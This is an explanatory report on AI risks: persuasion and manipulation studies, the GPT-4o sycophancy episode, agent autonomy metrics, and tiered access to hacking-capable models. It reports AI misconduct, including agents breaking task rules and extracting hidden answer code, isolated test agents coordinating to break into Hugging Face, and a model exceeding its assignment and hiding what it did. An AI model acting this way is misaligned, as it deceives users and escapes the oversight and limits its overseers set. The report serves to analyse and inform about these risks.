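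Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained an even smaller model, this time using conversation. Their Llama model, with 3 billion parameters, argued with another model about thousands of debating claims. The listener reported its position on a seven-step scale from strong opposition to strong support, and the persuader received a reward when the listener moved toward its side. Training raised the average movement over three rounds of argument from 0.21 steps to 0.38. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, moved the same listener 1.27 steps.

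All the listeners were AI models, and some were much easier to persuade than others. Even before training, the small Llama model moved a listener from the French company Mistral by 1.34 steps. Forty-five people reviewed a sample of transcripts and found the listener's changes of position reasonable, but that is much weaker evidence than if the model had changed those people's own minds. The 8-billion-parameter results are a better guide to persuading humans, and they suggest that a group with modest resources can approach the persuasiveness of a 2024 commercial model.

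### Whether accuracy separates persuasion from manipulation

The ability has good uses too. Fortune noted in 2025 that researchers at Cornell and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had used chatbots to make people question conspiracy theories. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports the trials, in which 2,190 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. One group then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which was told to answer that evidence, while a control group talked to it about something unrelated. Belief in the theory fell by 20% on average in the first group, and the effect was just as large two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and found 127 true and one misleading.

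This is the same technique that worked best in the British experiments, a stream of relevant facts, and here nearly all of them were true. This might suggest that a lab could leave its model's persuasion unrestricted and penalise only falsehoods. Since inventing facts did not make models more persuasive, the penalty might barely reduce their persuasiveness. It would also cover much careless or dishonest persuasion.

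But a persuader can also mislead people by choosing which truths to tell. Cheng and You build on an economic theory, Bayesian persuasion, that works out how far this can go even when the listener is perfectly rational and knows what the persuader is up to. Suppose that 30% of a shop's supplements work, and a customer will buy one only if it is at least as likely as not to work. Knowing nothing more, she buys none. The shopkeeper now picks a laboratory test that every working supplement passes, along with three in seven of the useless ones. That lets through the 30% that work and another 30% that don't:

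chance that a supplement works, given that it passed = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5

The customer will now buy any supplement that passed the test, and 60% of the stock did. Every result the shopkeeper reports is true, and he has told her how the test works. A stricter test would have helped her more, but he had no reason to choose it.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, makes a different distinction, between rational persuasion and manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) defines rational persuasion as offering facts and reasons that the listener is free to weigh. Manipulation gets around the listener's reasoning by misrepresenting the facts or exploiting weaknesses such as fear. By this definition, a true statement can be manipulative. For example, repeating an accurate description of a rare side effect to frighten someone out of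 a treatment they need would probably qualify.

Their nine experiments tested how much difference manipulation makes, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Some participants turned over cards with one-sided information. Others talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal. In one version the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency, and in the other they told it not to deceive. The topics were public policies, invented investment funds and invented food supplements. Afterwards the researchers invited people to act on their opinions, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

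Akbulut and colleagues compared the groups using odds ratios. If 20% of the card readers sign a petition, their odds of signing are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. If 30% of the people who talked to the model sign, their odds are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, and the odds ratio is 0.43/0.25, or about 1.7. A ratio of 1 would mean the conversation had no more effect than the cards.

On public policy, both versions of the model were better than the cards at strengthening opinions, reversing them and getting people to sign. The manipulative version used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies and the other version in 8.8%, but there was no significant difference in how well the two versions worked. On investments, the manipulative version was better only at strengthening views that people already held. On supplements, it reversed more opinions than either the cards or the other version. The other version was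 worse than the cards at strengthening opinions about supplements. Results from India differed from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so tests in one country may be a poor guide to results in another.

These findings are mildly encouraging for a lab that wants to forbid manipulation, because on some subjects its model would remain almost as persuasive without it. For the same reason, the ban would do little to stop a propagandist who is willing to persuade without manipulation. However, the experiments could not involve serious harm, and people may respond differently to pressure over their own health or savings.

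### The GPT-4o flattery episode

In all these experiments, someone told the model to persuade. In April 2025, OpenAI learned that a model can gain the wrong kind of influence without being told to. The company described what happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

OpenAI regularly updated GPT-4o with further post-training, which adjusted the model so that its answers scored higher on a set of reward signals. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This seemed sensible because a thumbs-down often means that something was wrong with the answer, but the signal could also reward the model for agreeing with users, since people like to be agreed with.

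OpenAI concluded that the new signal had weakened the main one, which had been holding flattery in check. It has not published the weights it used, but invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that an honest criticism of a business plan scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If approval counts for a tenth of the total, the honest reply wins:

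honest: 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 4 = 7.6
flattering: 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 9 = 6.3

If approval counts for half the score, the honest reply scores 6 and the flattering one 7.5. Over many answers, training would then push the model towards flattery, although nobody asked for it.

Before launch, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial that compared the reactions of a small number of users with those of people using the old version. The trial was almost bound to favour the update, because a test of whether users like a model rewards flattery for the same reason that the thumbs-up button does. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests that decided a launch measured sycophancy, so the testers had only an impression to weigh against good results. OpenAI launched the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

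The update reached all users by 25 April. People soon posted examples of ChatGPT praising absurd business ideas, and OpenAI wrote that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday 27 April the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to stop future launches, even when user tests are favourable.

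A flattering model makes people surer of opinions they already hold, which the measures used by Akbulut and colleagues would count as strengthening a belief. This can do harm even when nobody is using the model for propaganda, for instance when someone considering a reckless decision wants to hear that it is brave. Reducing flattery makes an adviser better, even if users give it fewer thumbs-ups, whereas reducing realism makes an image worse. A lab could therefore remove the hazard and improve the product at the same time, provided that it stopped treating user approval as the only measure of quality.

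Unintended influence can also come from sources other than user approval. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a developer trains a model to persuade on harmless subjects, as the maker of a shopping assistant might. They trained Qwen 2.5, a 7-billion-parameter open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on about a thousand arguments for uncontroversial claims, after removing every deceptive argument. They then presented it with simulated users who doubted some other claim, without telling it to persuade anybody.

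Before the training, the model argued for conspiracy theories in 23% of such conversations, and afterwards in 59%. On claims that nearly everyone would consider harmful, such as a defence of kidnapping, the rate rose from zero to 4%. The trained model tended to argue for one side, whereas the original had usually given both. These increases occurred even though the training arguments were truthful. Chang and colleagues counted attempts to persuade and did not measure whether the arguments would have convinced anyone. Larger models with stronger safety training might behave better.

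### What OpenAI and Google decided

Ten days before the flattering update reached everyone, OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as one of its most serious risks. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company tests models for dangerous abilities and decides what protections they need. In the first version, it tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models acting on their own. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), OpenAI's recent models had already reached "medium" on the persuasion scale. Fortune reported that under the old rules, the company would not release a model that scored above medium.

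The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) does not track persuasion because, according to OpenAI, it does not fit the five conditions for tracking an ability. The harm an ability could cause must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and new harm as harm that nobody could have caused as easily with the tools of 2021. The framework adds that many of the risks of persuasion need society-wide solutions, such as laws on labelling AI content.

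The framework does not specify which of the conditions persuasion fails to meet. Measurability is the least convincing explanation, because the experiments above measure persuasion, though slowly and at some expense. OpenAI more likely had the last two conditions in mind, since propagandists influenced elections long before 2021 and opinions shift gradually enough for opponents to respond.

In place of the tests, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three measures: the Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave; restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying; and investigations of misuse. All three guard against users with bad intentions, but they are of little use when a model becomes more persuasive by accident, as GPT-4o may have done between August 2024 and March 2025.

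Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that detects manipulated media, told Fortune that the change was a mistake "given the increasing persuasive power" of language models, and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, argued that persuasion could be extremely dangerous to children and to people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies lowering the priority of a risk just as their models approached it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in his *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted some of the other changes but not this one, and pointed out that persuasion was not even on the new list of abilities that OpenAI would keep researching.

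An AI safety researcher who spoke to Fortune anonymously thought the decision was reasonable. He said persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and is a vaguer risk than a chemical weapon or a cyberattack. He has a point about vagueness, since a rule that blocked any model able to change people's minds would also have blocked the one that talked people out of conspiracy theories.

Google did the opposite five months later, when its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) added a capability threshold for harmful manipulation, a level of ability at which the company must show that its protections are adequate before release. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, to a degree that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm on a large scale. Google recommends only moderate security against theft of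 such a model because it expects harm from manipulation to develop slowly and society to have defences. A similar view of the harm's speed probably counted against including persuasion at OpenAI, whose conditions put slow harms outside its framework altogether.

Google calls its threshold exploratory in the framework and warns that it may change substantially. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, still called it exploratory in March 2026. The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues provide the testing method, but they do not establish how large an effect would count as substantial, and a company can always decide that its latest model falls just short. Google planned to extend the experiments to audio, video and AI agents.

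Neither policy was designed to catch something like the flattery episode. Google's threshold concerns people who misuse a model to cause severe harm. OpenAI's old persuasion category would have led it to test whether the model could change users' minds, but the problem was that the model agreed with them. A simple test for flattery before every launch would probably have helped more than either policy.

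### Influence campaigns outside the laboratory

The campaigns that OpenAI has exposed look quite different from the nine-minute chatbot conversations that may be able to move political opinion by ten points. In August 2026 it banned accounts, very likely Russian, that had used ChatGPT to promote a supposed think tank called the International Burke Institute. OpenAI judged that the campaign "appears to have reached relatively small audiences". *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts in influence operation* (Constantinescu, 2026) reports that some of the associated Telegram channels had between 10,000 and 20,000 followers. Of 36 articles that OpenAI checked on the institute's site, 34 were copies of other people's work.

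The two campaigns in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, were more successful. One was Iranian. Its operators invented seven Western journalists and used them to place nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). They also posted AI-written comments on social media, which drew little attention. The other campaign was Russian and aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated it Category 5 on an impact scale of 1 to 6. That was higher than for any operation OpenAI had previously disrupted, so not all such campaigns have failed.

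The Russian campaign owed rather little of its effect to a persuasive model. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors (Huo, 2026, *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*). Those reports are not the best evidence of success, since people rarely report failure to their superiors. The operators also used ChatGPT to help fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. But much of what their front organisation published was real research by local staff, who apparently had no idea that they were working for Russians (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The material was effective because the operators used the old technique of publishing through a respectable-looking source.

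None of these campaigns appears to have relied on the thing that worked best in the experiments, a long conversation with each person. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that this will be the main obstacle outside the laboratory, because their participants were paid to be there and most people don't want to argue about politics with a machine. A rough calculation shows how much it matters. Suppose that one in a hundred of a channel's 20,000 followers agrees to talk to a propagandist's chatbot, that each conversation moves opinion by 10 points, and that 40% of the effect lasts a month. The average shift among the followers is then

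0.01 × 10 × 0.4 = 0.04 points

which no opinion poll could detect. If half of them talked to it, the shift would be two points, enough to decide a close vote.

The experiments probably overstate what a hostile government can do with its own chatbot, because foreign propagandists have trouble finding people who will talk to them for nine minutes. The results apply more directly to the labs that run popular chatbots. Hundreds of millions of people already go to those chatbots for advice, and a change in training reaches all of these users at once.

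## Agents that act without supervision

An agent is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser, an email account or a command line. It takes a step, checks the result and chooses the next step, until it judges that the job is done. Its mistakes can do damage directly, whereas a chatbot's bad advice does none until someone follows it. Customers pay for agents so that they can do something else while the agent works, but the longer an agent can work alone, the more harm it can do before anyone looks.

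### How METR measures autonomy

The best-known product metric for agents is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It rates the tasks an agent can complete by how long they take a skilled person, not by how long the agent runs.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes as a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time. It can be written as

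chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the agent's time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is 50%, so the horizon is the length of task that the agent should complete half the time. Suppose that h is two hours and b is 1. The agent will then complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour ones, and a customer who needs 80% reliability should give it half-hour tasks.

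A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at two-hour tasks about half the time overall, but its chances vary from task to task. OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Agents also tend to finish tasks several times faster than people do.

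In March 2025 the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models, was about 50 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. By May 2026 METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

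In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates, since few people will spend weeks on a test.

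The growth rate of time horizons is better established than the horizon of any one model. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler recalculated the results while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by no more than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI models, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

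METR's main tasks have clear instructions and results a computer can check, and agents do much worse on ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of agents. At 80% reliability, the horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as the one observed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. Faisal puts the observed horizons at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*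 (2026).

So a time horizon of a week means that agents can complete long computing jobs with nobody checking the intermediate steps, but not that a manager can leave an agent alone with a week of office work.

The metric can also reward the wrong behaviour. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model broke the task rules more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one case it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts. An agent that gets results by ignoring restrictions will look more capable on any test that checks only the result, and a lab that trains on such a test will encourage this behaviour.

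### One person with many agents

Autonomy makes misuse easier because it removes the need for accomplices. A large fraud used to require people to write to the victims, answer their questions and move the money. Each of them wanted a share and could go to the police.

An organiser's attention limits how many agents they can run. If each agent needs one minute of attention every ten minutes, one person can run ten. If each needs one minute every five hours, the same person can run 300. Honest businesses benefit in the same way, which is why labs advertise agents that need little supervision. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a review by a newsletter that had early access to the model, praised the model's ability to direct other agents and stay coherent through very long jobs, and put its cost at less than $6 an hour. At that price, 300 agents would cost up to $1,800 an hour, which is too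 much for a petty swindler but not for an organised gang.

Criminals may also get more use than businesses out of an unreliable agent. A scammer whose agent bungles half its approaches to strangers loses little, because he can try others, but a company would soon stop using an agent that sent the wrong invoice to half its customers. The 50% horizon is therefore the relevant measure for many kinds of misuse, while a business has to wait until the 80% horizon, or a stricter one, reaches the length of its tasks.

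Hundreds of agents working from one account are conspicuous, so a lab can still look for this kind of misuse on its own service, though not on open-weight models.

### Actions that nobody requested

Even when its user means well, an agent can do harm by exceeding its authorised scope, which is the set of actions the user has permitted. An assistant asked to find a cheaper hotel may search and compare prices, but it exceeds its scope if it cancels the existing booking to save time. This is misconduct by the model rather than misuse by the user, but the risk also grows with job length, the same product metric, because longer jobs give an agent more chances to overstep.

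Suppose that each step carries a chance p of a harmful action that nobody requested. Over n steps, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If an agent has an independent 0.1% chance of taking a harmful action at each step, the chance that it takes at least one is about 1% over 10 steps and 39% over 500. An agent that seems safe in short trials can therefore be dangerous on long jobs, even though the risk at each step is the same.

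If task length keeps doubling every 3.6 months, and the number of steps grows in proportion, jobs will have ten times as many steps after a year. At 5,000 steps, the chance of at least one harmful action is over 99%. The lab would have to cut the risk per step to 0.01% to bring the chance back to 39%.

The formula assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that what happens at one does not affect the chance of harm at another. This is probably not true of real agents, because harmful actions are much more likely in some jobs than in others. Suppose that nine jobs in ten are safe, and that the tenth cannot be completed by permitted means and carries a 1% risk of harm per step. The average risk per step is still 0.1%, but the chance that a 500-step job includes a harmful action falls from 39% to about 10%. Each difficult job would include about five harmful actions, and a tester who tried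 only ordinary jobs would find none.

### What approval prompts can do

The obvious remedy is to make the agent ask before it does anything risky. Let s be the share of harmful actions that trigger a prompt and c the share of those that the user recognises and refuses. The risk per step becomes

p × (1 − s × c)

If both shares are 90%, the risk per step falls from 0.1% to 0.019%, and the chance of harm over 500 independent steps falls from 39% to about 9%.

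If an agent asks the user a question at one step in ten, the user has to answer 50 questions during a 500-step job. At ten seconds each, the answers take only about eight minutes, but the user has to be there to give them. If the agent asks a question at one in the morning while the user is asleep, it waits until the user wakes up, and the user doesn't get the rest of the night's work they were paying for.

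The user also learns to stop reading the prompts, because more than 99% of them should be approved. On these figures, a 500-step job produces 50 prompts, of which on average 0.45 concern a harmful action. If the user grows careless and refuses only one harmful request in ten, the chance of harm rises back to about 37%, even though the user still answers every prompt.

Anthropic published some evidence of this habit in March 2026, when it reported that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of permission prompts. That does not prove carelessness, since most requests were presumably harmless. But Anthropic was worried enough about "approval fatigue" to offer a mode in which a second model, instead of the user, judges risky actions. In Anthropic's tests, that model missed 17% of a small set of real actions in which an agent had overstepped. If it checked every step in the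 example above and missed the same share, the chance of harm over 500 steps would be about 8%, with no interruptions for the user.

### Limits in shipped products

Early consumer agents often asked for permission. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, could use a web browser. It asked the user before placing an order or sending an email, and it handed control of the browser to the user when a site required a password or card details. It refused some tasks, such as banking transactions.

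Other limits work even when the user is not paying attention. A restricted account might let an agent read a calendar but not change it. A spending cap, such as a prepaid card holding $50, limits how much money the agent can waste. A sandbox is a computer, or part of one, from which the agent should not be able to reach anything else. These limits do little to make unrequested actions less likely, but they reduce the damage.

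Sandboxes can replace some permission prompts. Anthropic reported in 2025 that putting Claude Code in a sandbox reduced these prompts by 84% in its internal use. The agent could edit files and run programs freely inside the sandbox, and needed permission only to reach outside it. This works well for programming because most of the work can stay within one folder.

A personal assistant has no equivalent of the folder, because its work is dealing with other people. OpenAI launched Dots, personal agents for subscribers, in September 2026. Fortune reported that the company opened them to customers paying $20 a month on 2 December, in competition with Meta's agent, Muse. Dots can act proactively, and can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects.

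Two of Operator's limits are looser here. The user connects an account once instead of taking over to log in, and the agent can act without waiting for an instruction. Both changes make the product more useful, because an assistant that needs its owner for every login saves little time. They also make it harder to define what the agent is authorised to do. When a user asks for a hotel, the request shows roughly what the agent may do, but an agent acting proactively has to infer what its owner would have wanted.

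### The July 2026 break-in

In July 2026, a barrier meant to isolate AI agents failed at OpenAI. Agents that the company was testing for cybersecurity skill broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, although nobody had told them to. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

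This is hard to reconcile with the assumption that steps are independent. If each of 700 agents had decided separately, with a small chance of going wrong, only a few would have misbehaved. Here the agents could influence one another. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, told the Science Media Centre that tests of single agents cannot always predict how a group will behave, and that the group's size can change the outcome (*expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*).

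OpenAI used the incident to build a new test, which gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond its intended scope. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded the authorised target in 48% of cases when it ran without the safeguards used in the public product, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September to a limited set of organisations and then more widely.

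That is a large improvement, though a score of zero doesn't rule out a small risk. If a model never fails in 100 independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. The test also resembles an incident that OpenAI already knew about, so a good score is weaker evidence about other kinds of temptation.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, within weeks of GPT-6 Astra, and to build it into ChatGPT and Codex, its programming agent. The new model was supposed to handle more complex tasks without human help. On 28 September, the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had abandoned the launch, and OpenAI confirmed it.

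OpenAI scrapped the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had improved on "laziness", the tendency to stop before a job is finished, but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope or for how it told users about its work (Geo News, 2026, *OpenAI scraps planned October launch*, citing Reuters). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one for each of these problems.

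Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*, relays The Wall Street Journal's report that the model used outside tools and services in ways that went beyond its assignment, without asking permission, and sometimes hid what it had or had not done.

The improvement and the failures may have had the same cause. Training an agent to persist when it meets an obstacle makes it more useful. But a missing permission is also an obstacle, and the agent may try to get past it. OpenAI has not said whether this was the cause.

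Overstepping and concealment are worse together than separately. If an agent admits that it overstepped, its user has a chance to cancel an unauthorised order or apologise for an email, but if it conceals what it did, the user may not find out until the bill arrives. False reports also weaken approval prompts, because the user often has only the agent's own description of what it wants to do.

Outside experts mostly approved of the decision but disagreed about what should follow. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford told the Science Media Centre that it was "great news" that a company would stop a release. He said such choices should not depend on a voluntary process, and pointed out that OpenAI had not publicly defined scope or authorisation. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem does not necessarily fix it.

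Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted governments to set enforceable limits and thought talk of slowing down was irrelevant. Baronchelli favoured slower deployment until companies had dealt with the risks. He compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, which nobody would expect a manufacturer to sell. But he said OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely this model was to cause harm.

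The cancellation is good evidence that a lab will sometimes give up a more autonomous product because of how it behaves. OpenAI probably gave up less than it might have, since GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and the company had released two other GPT-6 models the week before. The cancellation also protected only customers. Jain said that OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company too, but that it sets "an extremely high bar" for what it ships to users. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test, so a decision about a public launch would not have stopped them.

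By mid-November OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which was one of the six models Hong tried on Epoch AI's work. In early December the security startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker of how often agents cheat on tasks, based on 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%.

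Differences this large suggest that a lab can make an agent both capable and fairly well behaved, because GPT-6.2 Astra is also among the strongest models available. However, cheating is not quite the same as exceeding authorised scope. Even at a cheating rate of 0.8%, someone who gave the agent 100 tasks like Gray Swan's would have a 55% chance of at least one case of cheating, if the runs were independent.

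### Whether to build fully autonomous agents

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues, all then at Hugging Face, argued that labs should stop short of full autonomy. The paper appeared more than a year before agents attacked the company. They rank AI systems by how much control the user gives up, with agents that write and run their own code without preset limits at the top. At each higher level, the system can do more for its user but also more damage, and the user has fewer chances to prevent that damage. They recall a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported that thousands of Soviet missiles were on their way, and people found the error by checking the warning against other systems. They conclude that a person should always be able to step in when an agent is acting.

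One reply is that human control is often weaker than this example suggests. The officers in 1980 had independent instruments to check and strong reasons to hesitate. The owner of a personal agent gets a stream of prompts, nearly all of them harmless, and sometimes has no information except what the agent supplies. Requiring a person to approve every action could take up much of their time without making the agent much safer.

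Waiting for a person's approval can also cause harm. An agent that guards a hospital's network at night may need to shut out an intruder within seconds, and the intruder may have copied the records by the time somebody approves the action. For jobs like this, a firm limit on what the agent can access is likely to protect people better than a request for approval.

Mitchell and colleagues could accept much of this, because they object to agents without limits set in advance, and a sandbox is such a limit. The disagreement is then mainly about whether the limits hold. The July break-in is strong evidence that they can fail with capable agents, even at a lab that is trying to contain them. Barez argues that testing cannot reveal everything a model might do in a new situation, so people also need ways to notice when an agent crosses a boundary and stop it.

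A narrower rule would tie autonomy to how easily someone can undo the result. An agent could sort a mailbox unattended, since its owner can always move a message back, but it would have to ask before sending one. This would keep requests for approval few enough for people to read. It would also remove some of the appeal of a proactive assistant, because many of the errands people most want to hand over, such as paying a bill or answering a client, are hard to undo.

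## Software skill that also finds security flaws

Programming is the task on which AI agents can work alone the longest, and a computer can check much of the result. Labs compete hard to sell this skill, but a model that programs well can also find the security flaws that let an intruder into a computer. During 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each decided to give the full hacking ability of their strongest models only to customers they had vetted.

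### Why a good programmer finds flaws

A security flaw is usually an ordinary programming mistake that an attacker can exploit. For example, a bank's program might reject any withdrawal larger than the customer's balance, but its programmer forgot to make it reject negative amounts. A customer who withdraws minus £100 would then add £100 to their balance. To notice this, someone reading the code has to work out what it does, rather than what the programmer intended, and think of inputs the programmer didn't expect. Programmers do the same when they debug, so a lab that trains a model to debug is also training it to find security flaws.

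In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic attributes the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model it announced on 7 April, to the model's skill at programming and reasoning. In the weeks before the announcement, Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of zero-days, flaws that the software's own developers don't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Such tools mostly feed a program unusual inputs and wait for it to crash, whereas a model can read the code and work out what its author overlooked.

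Defenders and attackers look for flaws in the same way, and both then check whether a suspected flaw is real. The surest proof is an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Defenders often need one because the people who maintain a program have little time for false alarms. The work differs only after that, when defenders write a patch to correct the program and attackers run the exploit against someone else's computer, and the conversation with the model may be over by then.

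Even a patch can help an attacker, because it shows where the flaw was and many people install it late. Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A company that installs patches once a week could be exposed for days.

A lab could try to make its model worse at hacking, but a model that can't recognise security flaws would probably leave more of them in the code it writes. The three labs have mostly kept the ability to find flaws and restricted who can use it.

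### How tiered access works

Tiered access gives vetted users functions that the general public does not get, and it doesn't require a second model. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to approved customers. According to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), they are the same model with different safeguards.

When a member of the public sends Fable a request, separate AI systems called classifiers first check for signs of misuse, including attempts to disguise it. If they find none, Fable answers with its full ability. In the version launched in June, if the classifiers detected a request about hacking, or about most of biology and chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user received a notice of the switch. The classifiers also looked for distillation, in which a rival collects a model's answers to train its own.

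A security worker who keeps running into the filters can apply to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. An individual has to show a passport or other official photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and describes its security work. Since 6 October 2026 the programme has had three levels:

- Defense Access covers tasks such as analysing malicious software and responding to an attack. Both individuals and organisations can apply.
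- Red Team Access is for organisations that break into systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. It covers up to 75 people in each.
- Specialized Access, for up to 25 people, covers tests on systems such as power grids and the networks that move money between banks. Anthropic reviews these applications together with the US government.

Approval removes only some of the filters. According to Cycode, a security company in the programme, Anthropic blocks two categories of request by default. It can unblock the first, dual-use work with a clear defensive purpose, for verified users. The second has almost no defensive purpose and stays blocked for everybody. An example is writing ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The programme's rules also forbid extortion and election interference at every level.

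Anthropic monitors both groups. When it launched Fable, it said it would keep all traffic on models of this class for 30 days so its staff could look for attacks spread over many requests. It promised not to train new models on this data and to log each time a person looked at it. Some organisations have since obtained exemptions. Monitoring is more important for verified users because they have fewer filters that could block a dangerous answer.

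A thief who takes over a verified account also gets the less restricted model. Anthropic therefore requires approved organisations to protect their logins with more than a password and to replace the digital keys to their accounts at least every seven days. The risk still grows with the number of customers. If each of 200 organisations had an independent 0.5% chance per year of losing control of an account, the annual chance of at least one loss would be 63%.

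### Mythos and Fable

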